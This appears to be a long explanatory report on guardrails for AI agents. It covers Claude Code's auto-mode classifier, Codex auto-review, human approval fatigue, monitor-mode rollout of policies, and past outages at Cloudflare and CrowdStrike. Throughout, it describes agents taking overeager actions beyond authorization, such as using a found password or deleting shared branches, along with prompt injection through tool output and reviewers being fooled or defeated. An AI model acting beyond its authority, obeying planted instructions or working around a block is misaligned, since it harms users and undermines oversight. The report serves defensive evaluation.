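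Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one for all Python scripts, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier. According to the changelog from Anthropic (2026), since September 2026 even read-only shell commands must wait for the classifier's decision when it runs on Anthropic's servers. If the server returns no decision, Claude Code blocks the command.

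The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removes tool output because an attacker may have planted instructions there. Anthropic tested other combinations on actions in which Claude had exceeded its authority. Adding the explanations and tool output made the results worse. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

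The classifier doesn't see tool output, so if Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the job's number in a list or made it up. A separate detector scans tool output for prompt injections, but it only adds a warning to what Claude reads.

The classifier compares the action with a list of things to block, such as sending internal data outside the company or switching off logging. It then checks a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorized the action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase, and Claude deleted branches on the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block such deletions, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

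A user can clear many blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the message has to name what makes the action dangerous. Telling Claude that it may force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, has no effect unless the user also names the branch. Users can also forbid actions in the conversation, and an instruction like "Don't push" holds until they lift it. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the ban is lost if that message is removed, so a lasting ban needs a deny rule.

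### Why the second stage misses more

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the two stages on synthetic data leaks as well as on the real calls mentioned earlier:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | False denials | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

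Claude takes an overeager action when it pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized, for instance by using a password it happened to find.

The second stage can clear flags but not add them, so it can reduce false denials only at the risk of more misses. Here it cleared about 810 of 850 flags on harmless calls and about five of 49 correct flags on overeager actions.

A team that worries more about misses than interruptions could require every reviewer to allow a request before it succeeds. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) combined three automated reviewers this way. Under this rule, each added reviewer can only reduce misses and increase false denials.

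In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might have treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to a force-push the user never mentioned. The user's messages help the classifier allow legitimate requests but also mislead it into allowing harmful ones. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

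Clear permissions are easier for a classifier to follow than vague ones. *Same Operation, Different Permission*, which did not test auto mode, checked whether eight configurations of automated reviewers follow authorization. Two were right on all 160 test inputs. Another allowed 72 of the 80 requests it should have denied, and three made between 14 and 32 errors each, including both wrong approvals and wrong denials. A good model can evidently follow a permission that someone has spelled out, but users of a coding agent often leave theirs vague.

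With only 52 actions behind the 17%, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%.

### What happens after a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue. Even if the classifier wrongly denies only 0.4% of calls, a long task will probably include at least one false denial, so the design depends on Claude being able to recover from most of them with just a retry. Anthropic says that Claude usually finds another path but gives no recovery rate.

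After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Users can't change either limit. If false denials were independent, the chance of any three consecutive checks all producing one would be about 1 in 16 million, so three denials in a row almost always mean that the agent is persisting with something harmful or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

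Nobody is available to answer questions during an unattended run. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. Now it refuses the action and lets Claude continue, so the rest of the task isn't lost, but this removes a safeguard against an agent that keeps trying.

The classifier blocks some actions even when the user approves them. These hard denials include sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and administrators can add others. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode, which takes one keystroke, or run the command personally. A hard denial therefore forces the user to make a deliberate choice but doesn't prevent the action.

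An organization that wants to block something completely needs a deny rule in its managed settings, which applies in every mode and takes effect before the classifier runs. The ordinary block rules it gives the classifier are weaker because, as Anthropic warns, a developer can override them by adding an exception.

The number of denials doesn't show whether they were correct. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false denial rate of 0.4% and 26 checked actions per session, about 10% of sessions would include a denial even if every action were harmless.

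### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work in a test environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester answered.

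The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped on its own. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people helped least where the classifier failed.

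Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who answered 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command would appear.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live company database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

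### How far the evidence reaches

The experiment strongly supports the narrow claim that many people approve plainly dangerous commands when they face a long series of prompts, and that the classifier catches most of those commands. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear how well the testers represent people guarding their own work. They had no code, data or customers of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with access to a live database. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Nobody has measured which effect was stronger.

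The commands also favoured the classifier, because Anthropic chose clearly dangerous ones and the classifier's known weakness is judging whether the user consented. Users have an advantage on that question because they know what they meant. The August article gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions, so the 17% from March is still the relevant figure. The experiment also doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked acceptable commands, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

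The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker because users choose the mode. Anthropic advises them to manually review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and an engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he does. If careful users switch to manual approval for their most dangerous work, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both modes are equally safe. But auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, because Claude stops less often, so a lower rate of harm per session would understate how much safer auto mode is per action.

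The percentages are also hard to compare because they cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind its safety systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in about 0.6 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.7 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

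All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but noted that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Later that month, an outside security researcher reported defeating auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

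Anthropic's own advice suggests that auto mode is probably safer than bypassing the checks or clicking through them, as a large share of users do. No published test compares auto mode with an attentive engineer reviewing a few important changes.

### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026, but it relies more on a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands there without asking. It has to request approval to go further, for instance to use the network. With auto-review, a second agent answers that request in the user's place.

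Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
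| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions under review | Nearly everything except safe tools and project edits | Requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages and tool calls | The same, plus tool output and the agent's visible messages |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| At the limit | Asks the user | Stops the agent's current turn |

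Codex's reviewer reads tool output, so it can check where a value came from, but attackers can also reach it with text planted in that output. OpenAI found in its own tests that the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. The reviewer also doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user can override a denial by selecting the denied action and approving a single retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can deny the action again if the policy forbids that kind of override. Codex also tells its agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route. Anthropic tried a similar message in Claude Code and withdrew it in October 2026, without giving a reason in its changelog.

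The published error rates don't show which reviewer is better. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions in synthetic cases, while Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real ones. Auto-review also caught 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when OpenAI added other categories, such as destructive deletions. OpenAI says many of the extra misses weren't serious.

OpenAI's usability figure has a different weakness. Auto-review approved 99.1% of actions in a sample that users had already approved. The other 0.9% are false denials only if the users were right to approve them. Approval fatigue gives reason to doubt that, so Auto-review may have caught some problems the users missed.

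Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times against each model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The models account for most of the difference. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so its 0% is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

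### From preview to default

Auto mode became a default less than five months after its launch. Anthropic released it as a research preview in the week of 23 March 2026 (*Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026*, 2026), at first only on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. According to Anthropic, it became available as an option on the Pro plan in the week of 18 May, and to customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud in the week of 1 June. On 14 August, a week after Anthropic published the experiment, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

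Under the August announcement, Enterprise plans stayed on manual approval in Claude Code to give administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's changelog for 28 September, auto mode then became the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, including Enterprise, and every provider. According to a note of 22 October, Enterprise administrators will receive an email before the default changes for their organizations. That note accompanies a rollout across most Claude apps, so it appears to concern apps other than Claude Code.

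An Enterprise user may still start in Manual mode, because older versions of Claude Code keep the old default and administrators can set a different one or turn auto mode off. Organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, also start in Manual mode. Unattended runs in recent versions do too, unless someone chooses otherwise. Nobody is there to approve actions during these runs, so Claude Code denies any action that needs approval and doesn't already have it.

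### When asking is the best choice

The cost rule for allowing or denying a call extends to asking. As before, q is the chance that a call is harmful, H the cost of a harmful call that goes through and D the cost of a false denial. Let c be the cost of asking once, and h the share of harmful calls that the reviewer refuses. If the reviewer approves every harmless call, asking costs c + q(1 − h)H on average. That is cheaper than both allowing and denying when

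c / (hH) < q < (D − c) / (D + (1 − h)H)

For the customer-service agent, D is $2 and H is $500. If each request takes $0.50 of an employee's time, the result depends heavily on h:

| Harmful calls that the reviewer refuses | Ask when the chance of harm is |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | Between 0.1% and 5.6% |
| 50% | Between 0.2% and 0.6% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | Never |

Asking is the best choice for a wide range of doubtful calls when the reviewer is attentive, but if the reviewer is as inattentive as the testers, the company should allow or deny each call without asking anyone.

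How closely a reviewer looks depends partly on which calls the guardrail sends for review. If it sent all 10,000 calls a day, one in 500 would be harmful. If it sent only the 118 that the detector flags, about one in seven would be, and a reviewer who regularly finds real problems has more reason to look closely. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had an internal prototype that worked this way before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

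None of these sources measures whether people catch more harmful actions when they get fewer prompts. A company can find out by planting fake harmful refunds in the real approval queue, with the payment disabled, and counting how many its employees refuse. It should repeat the test late in a shift, since Anthropic's testers refused far fewer commands after their first 50 prompts.

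## Running monitor mode and deciding when to enforce

A company can also test the guardrail itself by running it in monitor mode on live traffic before letting it deny anything. This gives good evidence about false denials, weak evidence about misses, and almost none about how the agent will behave once the guardrail starts denying its calls.

### The procedure

1. Name an owner and an exit date, and write down the results that would justify enforcement.
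2. Run the policy over recent recorded traffic, and repair whatever obviously misfires.
3. Switch on monitor mode, and log every verdict with its score and context.
4. Count the decision flips.
5. Label each flip as correct or false, label a sample of the other calls, and send planted harmful calls through the guardrail.
6. Adjust the rule or the threshold if necessary, and then monitor the new version for long enough to count its flips too.
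7. On the exit date, promote the policy, withdraw it, or set one new date for a specific repair.

The criteria come first because the people who judge a guardrail often built it and want it to succeed. The developer of the checker in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* wrote down the criteria for enforcement before reading the monitoring data, and fixed the rules for analysing the enforcement period before it began. The checker then raised no alarms in the first 12 days of enforcement. Following those rules, the paper reports the checker's precision as undefined rather than calling the 12 days a success, because there were no alarms to judge right or wrong.

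Speakeasy's *Guardrails* describes a tool that supports the second step by running a rule over recent agent sessions before the rule goes live. Reviewers mark each verdict as correct, a false positive or a miss. The tool keeps these marks, so a team can test a later wording of the rule on the same sessions. Replaying the sessions causes no additional harm because the calls have already happened. A team should also check that the policy can be enforced. Speakeasy's detectors for destructive commands only recognize activity after it has happened, so they cannot block it.

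A log entry is useful only if someone can later work out whether the verdict was right. For a refund, a reviewer needs the amount, the order, the customer's messages, what the agent had read, the score and the policy version. Strands Agents' *Guardrails*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, includes sample code for a monitor that prints only "WOULD BLOCK" and the first 100 characters of a flagged text. It prints nothing for texts that pass, so the operator can't tell how many texts the guardrail checked. The sample output includes a false denial, in which the guardrail flags the agent's own refusal to explain how to make explosives. Blocking a refusal would do little harm, so reviewers should also note how much harm each false denial would have done.

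### Reading AgentCore's metrics

AgentCore, which has separate modes for the engine and for each policy, reports on monitored policies through five metrics:

| Metric | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| LogOnlyMatches | Requests that the monitored policy matched |
| LogOnlyDecisionFlips | Requests whose outcome the policy would have changed |
| LogOnlyEvalIncomplete | Requests for which AgentCore finished only part of the evaluation |
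| ConfidenceScore | The detector's score |
| ConfidenceThreshold | The threshold set in the monitored policy |

AWS calls decision flips the key signal for promotion. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the policy would not block current traffic.

Zero flips is a sensible target for a fixed rule against something that should never happen, such as an email to every customer, but not for the detector in the running example. If no active policy already denies the same calls, the detector produces about 118 flips a day, and 18 of them are harmful calls it should stop, so a count of zero would mean it caught nothing. Whether to promote a detector depends on how many of its flips are false, which the metric doesn't measure.

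If a monitored policy would not have changed any outcomes, the number of requests it matched helps explain why. If it matched many, the active policies already produce the same outcomes. If it matched none, either nobody has tried the forbidden action or the policy checks the wrong field of the request. Sending a test request that should match will show which.

A count of zero is also meaningless if the check didn't finish. *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) describes a policy that covered two AI model services. AgentCore accepted the policy but couldn't evaluate it for one of the services, and denied every request to that service, including harmless ones. The fault was obvious because the engine was enforcing. In monitor mode those requests would have gone through, and the fault would probably have appeared only as incomplete evaluations.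 AWS warns that monitoring results for requests with incomplete evaluations may have missing entries, so an operator should read LogOnlyEvalIncomplete before trusting the flip count.

### Choosing a threshold from the log

AWS recommends starting with a plausible threshold, such as 0.7, and collecting scores from days or weeks of real traffic. A team with labelled examples can then calculate precision and the share of harmful requests caught at each threshold. It should adjust the precision for the share of live requests that are harmful. A team without labels can sample requests with high scores (0.8 to 1.0), low scores (0 to 0.2) and ambiguous scores (0.4 to 0.7), and classify them by hand.

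These bands leave out scores from 0.7 to 0.8. At a threshold of 0.7, the guardrail would deny requests in that range with the least confidence, so labeling them matters more than labeling most others.

The table shows how ten days of the running example might look if staff labelled every call that scored 0.5 or more. The split between bands is invented, and the team wouldn't know the figures in the last row.

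| Score | Calls | Harmful | Share harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 or more | 1,180 | 180 | 15% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1,500 | 8 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 5,500 | 2 | 0.04% |
| Below 0.5 | 91,820 | 10 | 0.01% |

The earlier cost rule, with its cut-off of 0.4% harmful, suggests a threshold of 0.6. But the estimate for that band rests on only eight harmful calls, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.1%. Even if the table is exactly right, lowering the threshold would save only about $100 a day and add about 150 false denials. The team could reasonably leave it at 0.7. Half of the misses are in the lowest row, where scores are too low for anyone to review the calls, so labelling by score is incomplete.

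AWS's documentation is unclear about which scores AgentCore records. It says that a monitored policy emits a score for every request, but it defines the ConfidenceScore metric as the score for a matched policy. If AgentCore recorded only scores above the threshold, an operator could use the log to justify raising the threshold but not lowering it. The operator can check on the first day whether low scores appear, or monitor several copies of the policy with different thresholds, each with its own flip count. The copies may cost extra because AWS charges for policy evaluations by use (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

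AWS's sample command for promotion lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 and switches on enforcement in the same update. The operator then has no flip count for the policy that is denying requests, because monitoring ran at 0.7. It's safer to change the threshold first, monitor for a few more days, and then promote that version unchanged.

### Counting false denials

The team can count false denials quickly, because the guardrail flags few calls. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per call, labelling a day's 118 flagged calls takes about an hour.

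One day's labels would include about 100 false denials, which puts the false denial rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. A week's labels would narrow the range to between 0.9% and 1.1%, which is unlikely to change the decision. The reason to monitor for more than a day is to include requests that don't arrive every day, such as weekend returns or complaints after a sale.

The reviewers should not know the guardrail's verdict, because a reviewer who reads "would block, score 0.82" beside a refund has a reason to agree with the guardrail. Lawyers face a similar problem when they use software to find relevant documents among millions for a lawsuit. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) warn that if assessors know how someone previously classified a document, there is no limit to the error that can result. To avoid this, the team can hide the scores and mix flagged calls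 with unflagged ones.

Labels should also describe what the agent did, even if the test was designed to produce something else. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 600 recorded runs by hand and changed 32 of the original labels (5.3%). In 14 of those runs, the agent avoided a violation that the test was designed to elicit, and in the other 18 it committed a violation in a test designed to be safe.

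### The rule of three

A fixed rule may produce no false denials at all during monitoring. Its false denial rate could still be above zero, but the clean record sets an upper limit. If the rule wrongly denies a share p of harmless calls, the chance that it denies none of n calls is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. When n is above 30, the result is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications.

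If a guardrail produces no false denials in 3,000 labelled harmless calls, its false denial rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, a result with no false denials would occur less than 5% of the time. In the running example, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 10 false denials a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the guardrail would need to produce no false denials in about 30,000 calls, or three days.

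This takes less labelling than it seems to, because only a flagged call can be a false denial. If a rule flags none of 3,000 calls and nearly all of them are harmless, the limit follows without anyone reading them.

The formula assumes that calls are independent, but false denials often cluster. For example, the $500 refund rule will produce no false denials in any week when the shop owes nobody a larger refund. Clustering also reduces the effective sample size. The 3,000 calls come from only about 300 tasks, so if false denials tend to affect whole tasks, it is safer to conclude only that fewer than 1% of tasks are affected.

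*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the side effects of medical treatments, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. A guardrail's owner should ask the same questions about a clean log. If nobody labelled the flags, a million calls without a recorded false denial are not evidence that there were none.

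### Measuring misses with planted cases

Misses are much harder to count. In the running example, the guardrail misses 2 harmful calls a day among about 9,880 unflagged calls. A random sample would need about 5,000 unflagged calls to contain one miss on average, and labelling them at 30 seconds each would take 42 hours. A 95% chance of finding at least one miss would require nearly 15,000 calls, more than a day's traffic.

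Reviewers' mistakes would then heavily distort the result. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless call in 1,000 as harmful, the sample of 5,000 would contain about five calls wrongly counted as misses and one real miss. A guardrail that misses 10% of harmful calls would appear to miss about 40%.

Lawyers have tried the same method on documents that their software set aside, and they call the share of those documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a customary sample of 2,399 documents, which can estimate elusion to within two percentage points. The refund agent's elusion is about 0.02%, a hundredth of that margin. If 2,399 unflagged calls contained no harmful one, there could still be up to 12 misses a day by the rule of three, or a miss rate of 41%. Grossman and Cormack conclude that samples of this size can expose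 a major failure in a document search but can't guarantee success. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) also notes that such estimates are sensitive to how common relevant documents are in the unexamined pile.

A team can avoid searching for harmful calls by planting calls it already knows are harmful. If the guardrail misses 30 of 300 planted calls, its miss rate on calls of that kind is probably between 7% and 14%. Any refunds among the planted calls should go to a dummy payment account.

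Each rule also needs a test that fails when the rule is switched off, because otherwise the test isn't checking that rule. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, the developer disabled one rule at a time and checked that the guardrail no longer caught the past incident that rule was written for.

Planted cases cover only the kinds of harm someone has thought of. The same checker caught all six known incidents in its test set but none of the four new patterns. Four cases are too few for the rule of three, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 53% on its detection rate for new patterns. The paper describes it as a tool for catching known failures when they recur. A company can get a harder test by having people who haven't read the rules write some of the planted calls.

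### What enforcement will change

In monitor mode, the log records what the agent does when the guardrail doesn't block it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training software by trial and error, calls this kind of test passive because the new system only records what it would have done while the old one keeps acting. In an active test, the new system makes real decisions for some users.

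Wu and Gong's guardrail, Sentinel, looks up facts that the agent can't see, such as whether a file is restricted to the personnel department. They applied it to 1,134 recorded runs containing 2,975 tool calls, once as a passive review of the finished runs and once in a simulation that checked each call before it ran. The verdicts were identical on every call.

This is the expected result for a fixed check, but a detector may be less consistent. When Jinno sent one threatening Japanese sentence to AgentCore four times, the guardrail blocked it three times, probably because the sentence's score was close to the threshold. If one in four attempts gets through on average, someone who tries four times has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. Monitor mode would not reveal this, because the first attempt always succeeds and nobody has a reason to retry.

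Identical verdicts also don't show how a task would have ended. In one of Wu and Gong's cases, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains three files, one of them restricted, and the agent shares all three. Sentinel's verdict is to block the call, but the recording continues with the files already shared. If the call had been denied, the agent might have shared the two permitted files, asked the user what to do, or pasted the restricted text into an email. Each would lead to different later calls, and Sentinel's later verdicts would also differ because they depend on what has already happened in the session.

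Verdicts that need a person's response are even harder to evaluate from a recording. In ten of the runs that Wu and Gong count as misses, Sentinel's verdict was to ask the user for clarification. The runs were already over, so nobody could answer, and the study can't show how many of those violations a user would have stopped.

A monitoring log is therefore reliable for each task only up to its first flip. In the running example, the 118 daily flips would fall in about 112 tasks if they were independent. The team can predict that enforcement will interrupt about 112 tasks a day, but not how many calls it will deny. An agent that retries a denied refund three times would add three denials, while one that gives up would never make some of the calls logged as flips. The team needs the recovery test described earlier to find out how many interrupted tasks recover.

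### When the traffic changes

A policy that passes in October may fail in January, when customers return holiday presents and large refunds become common. The number of flagged calls usually reveals such a rise in false denials, but it is a poor guide to new kinds of harm. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that when a classifier wrongly passes harmful content, its block count stays the same. A rule against prompt injection may have produced no flips simply because no attacker has tried an injection yet.

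Sandoval and Topcu built a monitor that reads the internal state of a safety classifier and estimates how often the classifier's verdicts are wrong, without needing labels for live traffic. They tested it by adding ten kinds of content not seen in training and gradually increasing the share of that content from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but by then the new content had reached a median of 11.5% of the traffic.

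Harmful calls are 0.2% of traffic in the running example, so they would have to become more than 50 times as common to reach that level. The share rose throughout the test, so a smaller but steady share might also raise an alarm eventually. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal state, which a company that rents its guardrail from a vendor usually doesn't have. For most teams, repeating the planted tests with new cases is more practical.

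### Limiting harm during monitoring

Monitoring costs about $8,800 a day more than enforcement in the running example. Reversing harmful calls afterwards recovers less than it might seem to, because some of the money is lost at each stage. If the guardrail flags 90% of harmful calls, reviewers recognize 80% of those, and the company recovers 75% of the money from the calls they recognize, it gets back 54% of the total. It would still lose about $4,600 a day, plus the staff's time.

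In the earlier cost comparison by class of call, payments made up 5% of calls but 80% of the harm. At the usual threshold, the detector flags only about 10 payments a day, so the company could require an employee to approve those while everything else stays in monitor mode. If the employee judged them all correctly, the extra cost of monitoring would fall to about $1,600 a day, and each decision would also serve as a label. Replaying the policy on old traffic first shortens the monitoring period further.

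### Promotion criteria for the customer-service agent

Before monitoring starts, the owner could write down the following criteria for the detector with a threshold of 0.7. The limits suit this example's invented figures, and another company would need its own.

| Subject | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | The head of customer service promotes or withdraws the policy on day 15 |
| Coverage | AgentCore fully evaluated at least 99.9% of tool calls on every day |
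| Version | Nobody changed the policy or its threshold in the last seven days |
| False denials | Staff labelled every flip from those seven days, and false denials came to no more than 1.2% of harmless calls |
| Concentration | The policy flagged no more than 10% of any common kind of legitimate request |
| Misses | The guardrail flagged at least 255 of 300 planted harmful calls |
| Recovery | In a test copy, the agent completed at least 75 of 100 ordinary tasks after a false denial |

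The requirement on misses allows for chance variation. A guardrail that really catches 90% of such calls will almost certainly pass, while one that catches 80% will pass about one time in 50. The concentration limit detects false denials that fall mainly on one kind of request, which the overall rate can miss. If the shop receives 50 requests a day to correct an overcharge and the policy flags all of them, the overall false denial rate could still be within 1.2%, but none of those customers would get their money back without help.

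If the guardrail fails a criterion, the team should fix the specific cause. If one kind of request accounts for most false denials, the team can write an exception for it. If the guardrail misses too many planted calls, the team can lower the threshold or change the detector. Any of these changes creates a new version, which needs its own seven-day trial. If the second version also fails, the owner should withdraw the policy, because a permanent trial uses up reviewers' time without protecting anyone.

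An owner can also deliberately keep a policy in monitor mode, as with the detector on order lookups. The owner should then record the decision and the reasons for it, so that nobody later thinks the policy is still on trial or is providing protection.

### Signs of a bad monitoring period

Unread logs are the easiest fault to test for. The owner can plant one blatant violation a week, such as a $50,000 refund to a dummy account, and record how long it takes someone to report it. If nobody does, the company is paying for a guardrail that is effectively off.

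Without labels, a team can count flips but may not know what the count means. If it falls from 118 a day to 60, the detector may have become more accurate, or fraudsters may have found requests that it doesn't recognize. A team in this position often raises the threshold until the number of flips seems bearable, which reduces complaints without anyone checking how much more harm gets through.

Running monitor mode without an end date does the most damage, because no single day's delay seems important. Moving to enforce mode can cause visible complaints that someone will be blamed for, while the harm that continues in monitor mode is already treated as normal. Some organizations have left other security controls in monitor mode for years. If there is an exit date, the owner has to explain any delay past it.

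## Switching enforcement on in stages and switching it back

A guardrail that has met its promotion criteria is ready to enforce, but not necessarily for everyone at once. Monitoring can't show how agents will react to denials, and changing a live guardrail can break things unrelated to its verdicts. In a staged rollout, the operator enforces the policy for a small group, watches a few measures, and then either widens the group or demotes the policy (returns it to monitor mode).

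### Three outages that began with a small change

Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites. On 2 July 2019, it changed a firewall rule in "simulate" mode, which logs matches without blocking anything. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, explains that the rule searched for a text pattern so inefficiently that the work grew much faster than the length of the text. A simplified piece of the pattern takes 23 steps to check three characters and 555 to check 22. Servers worldwide ran out of processing power, and sites returned errors for 27 minutes. Simulate mode did not prevent the outage because the rule still had to run.

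Cloudflare normally released software in stages, first to its own employees, then to some non-paying customers, and so on. It exempted firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to attacks, and this rule reached every server within seconds. At 14:02 engineers proposed switching the firewall off, but this took five minutes because the outage had also disabled the login to their control panel. The firewall then stayed off worldwide for 45 minutes while they tested a fix. Cloudflare restored a limit on processor use that someone had removed by mistake, inspected all 3,868 rules, and decided to stage future rule changes except during active attacks.

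On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to the security software on its customers' Windows computers, meant to collect data on new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between the update's format, which had 21 fields, and the installed software, which supplied only 20. Earlier updates accepted any value in the last field, so the software never read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of its data and Windows crashed.

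CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had crashed more than eight million devices (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*), and withdrawing it did not fix them. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later. Like Cloudflare, CrowdStrike had staged its software releases but not its rule updates. It has since added the missing checks, sends rule updates to progressively larger groups with a wait between groups, and lets customers choose when and where to receive the updates.

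Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when engineers disabled an internal tool for testing new firewall rules. The company was gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, and the tool couldn't handle the larger size. Engineers disabled it with a kill switch that reached all servers within seconds. They had used the switch before, but never on a rule that runs other rules, as Cloudflare (2025) reports. The software skipped the test rules as intended, but a bug that had existed for years made it fail when it tried to read their missing results. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

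Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) promised staged rollouts for configuration changes, with automatic reversal if a stage fails. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that the work was complete and that most internal configuration changes no longer take effect everywhere at once. One change made under the programme, intended to replace a risky manual process with a safer automated one, caused an outage on 20 February 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026).

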